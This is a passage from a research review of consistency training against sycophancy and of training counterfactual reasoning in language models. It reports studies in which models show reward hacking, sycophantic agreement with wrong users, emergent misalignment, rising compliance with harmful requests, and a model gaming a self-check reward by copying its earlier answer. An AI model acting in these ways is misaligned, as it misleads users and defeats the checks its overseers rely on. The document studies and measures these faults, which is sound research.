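where h is the list of activations for token t after layer l in the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model, which stays fixed. The double bars mean that training squares the differences between the two lists and adds them up.

The average covers only the tokens that both versions share at the end of the prompt, because matching every position made training unstable. If the prompt is "I like answer A, but what do you think?" followed by a question, ACT compares the activations on the question. These differ even though the words are identical, because in one version the model has already processed the user's opinion. The loss doesn't include the model's response, so ACT doesn't train the model on any answer.

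Irpan and colleagues trained five models with each method on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer: before / ACT / BCT | Accuracy on clean questions: before / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 64.0% / 61.7% | 61.0% / 58.6% / 61.6% |
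| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 82.4% / 80.0% | 76.9% / 77.7% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 73.3% / 74.0% | 65.9% / 66.5% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 80.1% / 79.5% | 81.4% / 83.3% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 86.7% / 89.2% | 90.3% / 87.8% / 89.1% |

ACT and BCT worked about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT improved results by 15 points, less than half the 37-point improvement from copying the activations directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five models, followed wrong suggestions less often even before training. BCT improved it by about three points, while the change from ACT was within the margin of error. Both methods slightly lowered its accuracy on clean questions. The Gemini experiment was run with the model's reasoning mode off, and it doesn't show that Google used either method in a released product.

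Clean accuracy rose in seven of the eight Gemma comparisons, by up to 1.9 points, which seems to conflict with the GPT-3.5 result. Most of these gains are close to the margin of error, and Irpan and colleagues chose the best of several training runs partly by accuracy. ACT produced some of the gains without training on any answers, so the models may have become better at handling multiple-choice questions, as Irpan and colleagues suggest.

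The source of the target responses can matter more than the choice between ACT and BCT. Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the responses that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua's experiment. After this training, Gemini's accuracy on clean questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often.

Both methods can also make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably when a user disguises them. Here the clean prompt is the plain request, and Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model already refused in that form. On one test, BCT reduced the share of disguised requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. But on one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, BCT also reduced the share that the model answered from 98.1% to 73.1%. Africa and Mani found that consistency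 training can strengthen misbehaviour in models that already misbehave on clean prompts, so it is important to limit the training data to requests that the model already refuses.

### Matching attention and intermediate layers

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to two other parts of the model. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier tokens. A head's weights for one token add up to 1, so weight given to the user's guess leaves less for the question. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises differences between a head's weights on the shared text with and without the cue. It measures these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

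After attention, each layer processes every token separately in a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The second method, MLPCT, compares the intermediate activations in this block with and without the cue. It uses cosine distance, which measures how much two lists of numbers differ in direction, regardless of their size. Training keeps the MLP's parameters fixed and adjusts the attention parameters so that the MLP receives similar inputs in both cases.

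On average across five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, AttCT reduced the rate of biased reasoning on one test to about 2% of its original level, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did much better than BCT. On another test, which used MMLU questions, ACT did best and reduced the rate to 3% of its original level. These figures aren't comparable with the 37% reduction that Chua and colleagues measured on kinds of cue that were not in the training data, because a test on held-out data may contain new questions with a familiar kind of cue.

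Gautam and colleagues also found that ACT, AttCT and MLPCT have related effects inside the model. Training on any one of the three reduced the losses of the other two, whereas BCT mostly reduced its own loss. They concluded that BCT changes the model differently. In an earlier comparison on Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart during BCT.

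Matching internal states works best when the problem is how the model processes the prompt. Gautam and colleagues tested a model that became increasingly agitated as a user kept rejecting its answers. All three methods that match internal states made the agitation worse, while BCT, which trains on whole responses, nearly eliminated it. But the BCT model fulfilled 87% of harmful requests on a separate test, up from 49%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response when the user wants something harmful.

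### Correct cues and new positions

The experiments above tested models on cues that pointed to wrong answers, so they couldn't show whether the models had learned to recognise a bad cue or just to give all cues less weight. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared these possibilities in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and AttCT on the same data. They also included a reinforcement-learning method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which rewards a model for giving the cued answer about as often with the cue as without it.

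Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and added a cue to either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, both models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions. Afterwards, they followed both kinds far less often. The drop for correct cues ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues, depending on the method. Each loss is lowest when the model ignores the cue, so training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing correct cues from wrong ones.

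Whether this counts as a fault depends on how reliable the cues are. If users' guesses are no better than chance, the model loses nothing by ignoring them. If users are right 80% of the time on questions where the model is right 60% of the time, ignoring their guesses discards useful evidence. A similar problem arises when a user offers a valid correction.

Better targets didn't solve the problem. In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues used gold labels to keep the right targets, correct wrong ones when the cue was right, and discard the rest. The model kept more of its response to correct cues, but it also resisted wrong cues less. They point to a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time. Wang and colleagues rewarded correct answers whether or not the cue was right. Their models still performed well when the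 cue was right, but the method depends on gold labels.

The position of the cue also mattered. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. For cues that had influenced the original Llama model equally in both positions, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it effective against cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the beginning.

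One reason may be that training leaves the mechanism in place. The same group had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt, they corrected 60% to 91% of the trained models' remaining cue errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The cue therefore still affected the answer through the same heads, but less strongly.

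These models were small and answered with a single letter, whereas Chua and colleagues developed BCT for written reasoning. There is some evidence that larger reasoning models behave the same way. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, after training similar to BCT, agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

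A model can also appear to resist misleading cues because it is biased towards one answer letter. After rate-matching training, Gemma answered D to 54% of clean questions. A model with this bias will rarely follow a cue to A, B or C, so it scores well on a test of resistance to wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test without questions whose right answer was the letter the model chose most often, and counted every wrong answer as following the cue. For cues just after the answer options, rate matching then removed only 18% of the errors, compared with 36% for BCT.

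## When consistency training strengthens the wrong behaviour

If a model already behaves badly on clean prompts, BCT and ACT could make that behaviour more common. Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested this by deliberately giving models a fault and then applying seven kinds of consistency training.

### Four faults and seven methods

Africa and Mani first fine-tuned each model to show one of four faults:

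- Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded. The models learned from examples of programming tasks, and 24 test tasks checked whether they would also, for instance, pick the most lenient grader.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. The models learned to give risky financial advice, then answered 56 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
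- A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. In the training reviews of restaurants, the word "ambiance" appeared only in positive ones. The test reviews reversed the pattern.
- For sycophancy, the models saw about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.

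After this training, the average rate of the fault was 76.1% for reward hacking, 18.0% for emergent misalignment, 40.3% for spurious correlations and 77.6% for sycophancy.

Besides BCT and ACT, they tested five methods that produce pseudo-labels for a second round of fine-tuning. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three sampled answers. Diverse-decoding generates three answers by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format. In self-refinement, the model reviews and rewrites a draft. In self-rewarding, the model grades its own answer from 0 to 5, and training includes the grade with the answer.

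The experiments used five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each trained with five random seeds, and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, each trained once. Repeating this for four faults produced 108 faulty models. The paper reports 602 runs of consistency training, but the counts in its appendix add up to 682. The main text gives a total of 80 runs for ACT and BCT together, while the appendix lists 80 for each.

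### Which faults became less common

The size of the change varied widely, so the main measure is the share of runs in which the fault became less common. A share of 50% would mean no tendency either way. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, reliance on spurious correlations in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. The table gives this share for each method on the smaller models, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

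| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse-decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
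| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |

The paper also reports that reward hacking fell in 74% of runs with diverse-decoding and self-refinement, with smaller average falls of 21.5 and 9.9 points. These figures apparently include the two runs with 70-billion-parameter models, neither of which reduced reward hacking. A fall in 20 runs would be 80% of 25 runs but 74% of 27.

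Whether reward hacking fell depended heavily on the method. When ACT and BCT are excluded, it fell in 72 of 135 runs (53%), which is close to chance. The results for sycophancy were more uniform, and no method reduced it in more than half of its runs. Africa and Mani calculate that such a lopsided result would almost never occur by chance, but they treat the runs as independent. Many runs started from the same faulty model, so the calculation overstates the evidence.

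The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%, the models averaged 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT. A model that has lost most of its ability may be unable to exploit a grader. In the sycophancy test, the judge had to label each response as either agreeing with or correcting the user, so a confused response could count as agreement. The MMLU scores for the other five methods are a poor comparison because the appendix reports MMLU results inconsistently. Grouped by method, the average scores are about 52%, but grouped by model, the same 482 runs average between 25% and 42%.

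Consistency training also changed behaviour it didn't target. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the induced fault became less common.

### Whether selection explains the changes

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers could strengthen a fault if faulty answers tend to get higher scores. Africa and Mani analyse this for a model that draws k independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. They prove that if η(s) never falls as s rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and increasing k never makes the fault less likely. If η(s) never rises with s, both results are reversed.

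For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. If 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are faulty, a random answer is faulty 40% of the time. With three samples, the chance that at least one gets a high score is 7/8, so the selected answer is faulty with probability

7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%

With eight samples, this rises to almost 60%. If the two fault rates are swapped, selecting from three samples reduces the fault rate from 40% to 25%. If both groups are faulty 40% of the time, selection makes no difference, however many samples the model draws.

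The measurements were closest to the last case. Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score and found that the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For diverse-decoding on reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Always selecting from the group with the highest rate would add only about five points to the average, but reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points in the runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

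They also varied the number of samples, k, for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. With one sample there is nothing to select from, so a large effect at k = 1 must come from something other than selection.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Diverse-decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
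| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

One sample worked about as well as any larger number, or better. However, this test covered one model and one fault, and its figures conflict with the main experiment. In the main experiment, diverse-decoding with three candidates reduced reward hacking in the same model by 61.3%, but in this test two or four candidates increased it. The paper also gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this test but about 76% for the same model elsewhere. The table is therefore evidence against a steady benefit from more samples, but its individual values are unreliable.

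Africa and Mani suggest that the main cause is instead a shift in distribution, meaning that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from the model's normal output. They define the shift as the average divergence between the two distributions. But at k = 1, self-confidence trains on ordinary samples from the model, which differ from its normal output only because the sampling settings favour probable tokens. The shift should be small by that definition, so the sweep does not provide enough support for the explanation.

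Another test suggests that the source of the labels matters. Replacing half of the pseudo-labels with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the induced fault increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. With responses from the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the reduction fell from 24.9% to 2.4%, so a stronger source did not give better results. The starting figures of 19.5% and 24.9% are both for the condition with no labels replaced, so the difference between them gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

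### Training on the model's own answers without selection

To separate the effect of consistency methods from the effect of further fine-tuning alone, Africa and Mani trained four of the smaller models on their own outputs. Each model wrote one response per prompt, always taking the most probable token, and training used every response without scoring, filtering or revising it. They ran this control 20 times for each fault.

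Reward hacking fell in 70% of the control runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. Much of the improvement on these faults therefore does not require checking for consistency. In matched runs, however, diverse-decoding reduced reward hacking by about 29 points more than the control, and BCT by about 34 points more.

Sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five pseudo-label methods. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the increase, even if they don't explain most of the other effects. This conclusion fits a further test, in which a separately trained reward model picked the best of several answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

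The evidence that selection causes the increase in sycophancy is still weak. Self-refinement and self-rewarding produced the largest average increases of the five methods, but neither chooses among candidate answers. Self-refinement rewrites a single draft, and self-rewarding grades a single answer. Only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than the control in matched runs, by 7.2 points. The control's average change was close to zero, but sycophancy fell in only 6 of its 20 runs, which is not far above the share for most of the other methods.

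Africa and Mani offer a broader explanation for why sycophancy persists while reward hacking often fades. Agreeing with the user is one simple strategy that works on every prompt, whereas each hack depends on the task. The sycophantic responses they read followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a great deal. They also gave the same prompts to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models, and found that the two models' responses diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This fits the idea that consistency training preserves stable errors and removes variable ones. But comparing two models doesn't directly measure how stable either fault is within one model.

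### Why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in other experiments

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT made most models less sycophantic, but in Africa and Mani's experiment both methods usually made models more sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. An ordinary model usually gives a sound answer to the clean prompt, so training on that answer reinforces good behaviour. The models in their experiment were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts, so training reinforced the sycophancy.

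The newer method from Han and colleagues also depends on the model already behaving well on clean prompts. A developer can check this before training by testing the model on clean prompts with known answers.

One of Africa and Mani's examples raises a doubt about this explanation. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped prompt, a user proposes 14, with faulty working, and asks whether it is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious how an answer to it could be sycophantic. The tasks also differ, since the first is to calculate an answer and the second is to check someone else's. Pairs like this, or the damage visible in the MMLU scores, may explain part of the increase.

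Later work by the same research group includes a case where the clean behaviour was sound. In inoculation prompting, a developer trains a model on bad examples together with an instruction to misbehave, so that the model won't misbehave without the instruction. The bad behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles that instruction. Gautam and Shah, in *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, used consistency training to reduce this problem. Under a system prompt asking for a "malicious evil" assistant, the trained models misbehaved about 11% to 17% of the time, compared with an average of 60.1% for the base models.

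### How far the results apply to ordinary models

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. With the five pseudo-label methods, its sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points, while that of the instruction-tuned version fell by 0.2 points. The average increase across all five smaller models was about 4.1 points, which implies an average of about 0.3 points for the other three. Some models may have had little room to get worse, because the average starting rate was already 77.6%.

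Africa and Mani credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, with protecting the instruction-tuned model. The two Llama versions also differ in other training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Their explanation runs against a common view that preference training makes models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of fully open models and found that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training playing a secondary role. That finding is compatible with a protective effect but doesn't establish one. Africa and Mani advise reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterward, since developers sometimes apply such methods to base models.

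Model size may also matter. In the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking always rose and emergent misalignment always fell. Sycophancy fell in four runs but rose by 8.2 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which would make the behaviour harder to remove. They trained each of these models with only one seed per fault, so the reversal could be specific to those two models.

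The measurements also rely on automated judges. GPT-4o rated the answers to the emergent misalignment questions from 0 to 100, and a rating below 30 counted as misaligned. Africa and Mani repeated the analysis for 75 runs with cutoffs from 20 to 40, and misalignment fell in at least 96% of them at every cutoff. The exact cutoff made little difference in those runs, but they can't be typical, because misalignment fell in only 72% of all runs. Changing the cutoff also wouldn't reveal a consistent mistake by the judge.

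Gupta and colleagues also trained their two instruction-tuned models, which had no induced fault, on the models' own clean answers without any cues. This reduced cue following in Gemma-2-2B by about two thirds as much as BCT did, but increased it in Llama-3.1-8B. When they later fine-tuned their consistency-trained models on harmless instructions, cue following rose for every method, as it did in the original models. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when nothing in the training data rewards agreement with the user.

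## Training models to work out what would have happened

Consistency training doesn't teach a model how its answer should change when a relevant fact is different. Other methods train this ability directly by asking the model what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, and rewarding the right answer. Models can learn to answer such questions, but there is much less evidence that this reduces their errors on other tasks.

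### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided counterfactual inference into three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the relevant facts that nobody observed.
2. Intervention: change one thing and keep the inferred facts the same.
3. Prediction: work out the new outcome.

In the earlier example of the late train, abduction is the step of finding the five minutes of delay that the broken signal didn't cause.

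*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) turns these steps into questions about short computer programs. One of its programs takes a visible input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, the program returns x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program received x = 10 and returned −4. What would it have returned if x had been 20? Since r − 10 = −4, the hidden number r must have been 6. Keeping r at 6 and changing x to 20 gives 6 × 20 = 120.

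Running the program again with x = 20 wouldn't answer the question, because the program would draw a new r and could return 22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 or 160. If the question states that r is 6, a model can compute 120 without abduction. Vashishtha and colleagues call this an interventional question and argue that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning contained only such questions.

Sometimes several hidden values fit what happened. Suppose the program divides its result by 4 and returns the remainder. If it received x = 10 and returned 0, r could have been 2 or 6. With x = 20, r = 2 gives 22, which leaves a remainder of 2, and r = 6 gives 120, which leaves 0. We can't tell from the evidence which remainder the program would have returned, so a complete answer lists both.

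### What happens when a fact is hidden

Programs are useful here because a computer can check the answers by running the program with every hidden value of r that fits the observation and recording the results. Vashishtha and colleagues generated many programs from a small set of templates and wrote two versions of each question, one that hides r and one that reveals it.

They did the same with word problems. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and a service fee per tray that the problem doesn't state. The total is $353.88, and the question is what eleven trays would have cost. Six discounted trays come to $350.88, so the fees were $3.00, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. The interventional version of the problem states the 50-cent fee.

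| Model | Accuracy with the hidden amount stated | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 79.7% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.4% | 39.0% |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy on programs fell by 25% to 40% for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy also varied with the type of program. With r hidden, o4-mini gave the exact set of valid answers for 90.2% of long programs made of if-else rules, but only 42.3% of programs with three hidden inputs.

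Part of the drop comes from the scoring. When r is hidden, a question may have several correct answers instead of one, and a model has to list them all for an exact match. On short if-else programs, o4-mini scored 76.2% for exact matches but 91.1% on a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists, so many of its failures were incomplete or slightly wrong lists. Scoring can't explain the whole drop, because models also did worse on problems like the catering one, which has a single answer.

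Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that some models assumed an arbitrary value for the hidden input when the program looked complicated. Others split the problem into more and more cases without resolving them. The researchers also count trying every possible hidden value as a failure, which seems harsh, since this is a valid way to find the value if the model finishes the search.

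Some evidence suggests that more reasoning helps newer models. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how simulated software services would behave after a change to their code. In a small trial of changes with delayed effects, DeepSeek V4-Flash correctly predicted 20 of the 37 affected steps (54.1%) with its reasoning mode off and 29 (78.4%) with it on. The paper describes the trial as preliminary and unrepresentative.

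### Imitating solutions or reinforcing correct answers

Vashishtha and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to three small Qwen2.5 models, using only short if-else programs. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote solutions for the small models to imitate. For reinforcement learning, each small model wrote 24 solutions per question, and GRPO rewarded those that gave the exact set of valid answers. The table shows the share of exact matches for the largest and smallest of the three models.

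| Model and training | Short if-else (trained) | Long if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| 1.5B, original | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
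| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on every kind of program that was absent from training. It also made all three models more accurate on the word problems with hidden amounts, even though the training contained only code, while the gains from supervised fine-tuning did not carry over to these problems. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises poorly. Their results are slightly more favourable than that, since it improved exact matches on programs with three hidden inputs by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model.

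The smallest model learned the type of program it was trained on better by imitation than by reinforcement learning. It began with only 5.3% exact matches, so reinforcement learning probably had few correct solutions to reward.

The teacher answered 63.1% of the while-loop questions exactly, but the 7-billion-parameter model that imitated it answered only 2.1%, so the teacher's ability wasn't what limited the students. To find out why they did so much worse, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate each solution from 1 to 5 for planning, meaning whether it followed Pearl's three steps in order, and separately for the accuracy of its calculations. On unfamiliar programs, the fine-tuned models went back to guessing hidden values or splitting cases, and their planning scores fell sharply. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept the highest planning scores, but their calculations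 became less accurate.

These ratings are only a rough guide to what a model can do. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on planning than the 32-billion-parameter version for three of the four types of program, but gave fewer exact matches on all four. Good planning also helped little with while loops, where even the best of the three small models got about 90% of the questions wrong after reinforcement learning.

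### Learning to infer a hidden amount from examples

Programs and word problems require many skills at once. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (*Counterfactual reasoning*, 2025) isolated counterfactual inference by training small models from scratch on sequences of numbers.

Each sequence contains pairs that follow the rule y = βx + u. The slope β is the same for every pair in a sequence, while u is a random amount that differs from pair to pair. The model sees the pairs but not β or u. The prompt then picks out one pair and asks what y would have been for a different x. The answer is

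y_new = y + β(x_new − x)

If the slope is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3 and y = 7, then the hidden amount u must be 1, and changing x to 5 gives 11. A model that worked out the slope but ignored u would answer 10. To get 11, a model has to estimate the slope from the other pairs and carry over u from this one.

All four types of network that Miller and colleagues tested learned to do this. A transformer, the design behind current language models, made the smallest errors and needed the fewest example pairs. When the researchers removed its attention layers, extra examples no longer helped, as one would expect, because the model needs attention to carry information from the example pairs to the question. Spreading the same eight attention heads over more layers reduced the error, which suggests that the model builds up the answer in stages.

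Training on sequences that covered more settings of the slope and noise also reduced the error, even when the test settings came from a different distribution.

Miller and colleagues also prove that counterfactual prediction reduces to transforming the observed values, as in the formula above, if the observation determines the hidden amount exactly. The programs that return only a remainder don't meet this condition, because several hidden values fit the same remainder. The study therefore covers an easier kind of inference than those programs require. The researchers also gave the models the correct counterfactual answers throughout training, so the study shows that a transformer can learn the skill but not that a model acquires it from ordinary text.

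### Scoring the real and imagined outcomes together

To judge whether one event caused another, a model has to answer correctly both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces measures that score the two answers as a pair.

The main example is a puzzle about a party. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies, and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy, or if he gets at least 10 himself. Suppose Anna gets 5, Bill gets 7 and Dave gets 3. Dave is happy, but he wouldn't have been if Anna had been unhappy, so her happiness was necessary for his. If Dave had received 11 candies, he would have been happy either way, and Anna's happiness would not have been necessary.

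The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which the model's two answers imply the wrong conclusion about necessity. A similar rate covers sufficiency, which is whether the cause would have produced the effect in cases where neither happened. Two further rates cover the remaining combinations. Despite their name, these rates measure whether the model's answers match the true ones, not whether they agree with each other, so they require gold labels.

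Scoring factual and counterfactual answers as a pair can distinguish models that have the same accuracy on individual questions. Suppose two models each get 20% of the factual questions and 20% of the counterfactual questions wrong, and a verdict is right only if both answers are. A model whose factual and counterfactual errors fall on the same cases gets 80% of the verdicts right, while one whose errors never overlap gets 60%.

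Hüyük and colleagues used the joint score for preference training, a method they call causal consistency feedback. The model answers the factual and counterfactual questions in one dialogue, and training favors pairs of answers that imply more correct verdicts. They trained Microsoft's small model Phi-3 mini on the party puzzle. Training on only one kind of question reduced errors on that kind but didn't improve the verdicts about sufficiency. The joint method improved both kinds of answer and the verdicts.

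They then tested three problems closer to real life, about breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school mathematics. They also checked whether training on one causal relationship improved verdicts about another. In the table, A → B means that A affects B, and the figures are average inconsistency rates relative to the original model. A figure of 0.50 means half as many wrong verdicts as the original model gave, and a figure above 1 means more.

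| Test | Factual questions only | Both kinds, scored separately | Both kinds, scored jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause and effect as in training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A → C, after training on A → B and B → C | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B → C, after training on A → B and A → C | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
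| A → B, after training on A → C and B → C | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Joint scoring was slightly to moderately better than separate scoring in four of the six tests. More importantly, every method made the model worse when the cause was familiar but the effect was new, and joint scoring made it worst. The model may have applied the rule it had learned for one effect to another. A developer who tested only the relationships used in training would have seen wrong verdicts fall by half and missed the decline on new effects.

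The benefit of counterfactual questions is also less certain than it appears from the first two columns. On these three problems, each method used the same number of cases, so models trained on both kinds of question saw twice as many questions.

### Altered rules

Some well-known tests use "counterfactual" for a task with an unusual rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10, and checked separately that they knew how to count in each base. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100. A model that has mostly memorised ordinary sums will do well in base 10 and badly in the others. As Vashishtha and colleagues point out, this doesn't test abduction, because the question contains everything the model needs.

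Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems hasn't removed this weakness in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models on altered problems. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.2% on these, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14, but the model still used the standard order.

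A model can score low on counterfactual questions even when it has the ability to answer them. On the formal questions in *CounterBench* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 scored 49.3%, about the same as guessing. When a prompt led it through explicit steps, including abduction, it scored 91.8% without any further training. The same steps raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 49.6% to 58.9%, so they seem to help mainly models that can already carry out each step.

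### Checking an answer by undoing the change

The training methods above need correct answers to counterfactual questions. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that works without them. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. In the catering problem, the model might work out the cost of 6 trays, then 11, then 6 again.

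Lin and colleagues used this to filter answers, making the model start again until the two matched, which took about four attempts on average. Filtering improved the results of most models they tested on versions of GSM8K with an added condition or irrelevant information, though Qwen models needed a different prompt to benefit on the problems with irrelevant information. It helped Llama models on altered programming questions but made others worse. On the original GSM8K, it added little or nothing to what the worked examples in the prompt achieved.

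They suggest that the models had memorised much of GSM8K, so careful reasoning helped less. More fundamentally, the check can't detect a stable error. If the model undoes the change correctly, the third question is the same as the first, so the error will produce the same wrong answer both times.

When training rewards the match, the model can earn the reward by copying its first answer into the third, because it writes all three answers in one response. Lin and colleagues saw this shortcut in a small Llama model when they trained it for longer than usual. They recommend stopping training early or generating the three answers separately, which takes more computation but keeps the first answer out of the context when the model writes the third.

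### Whether the skill reduces other errors

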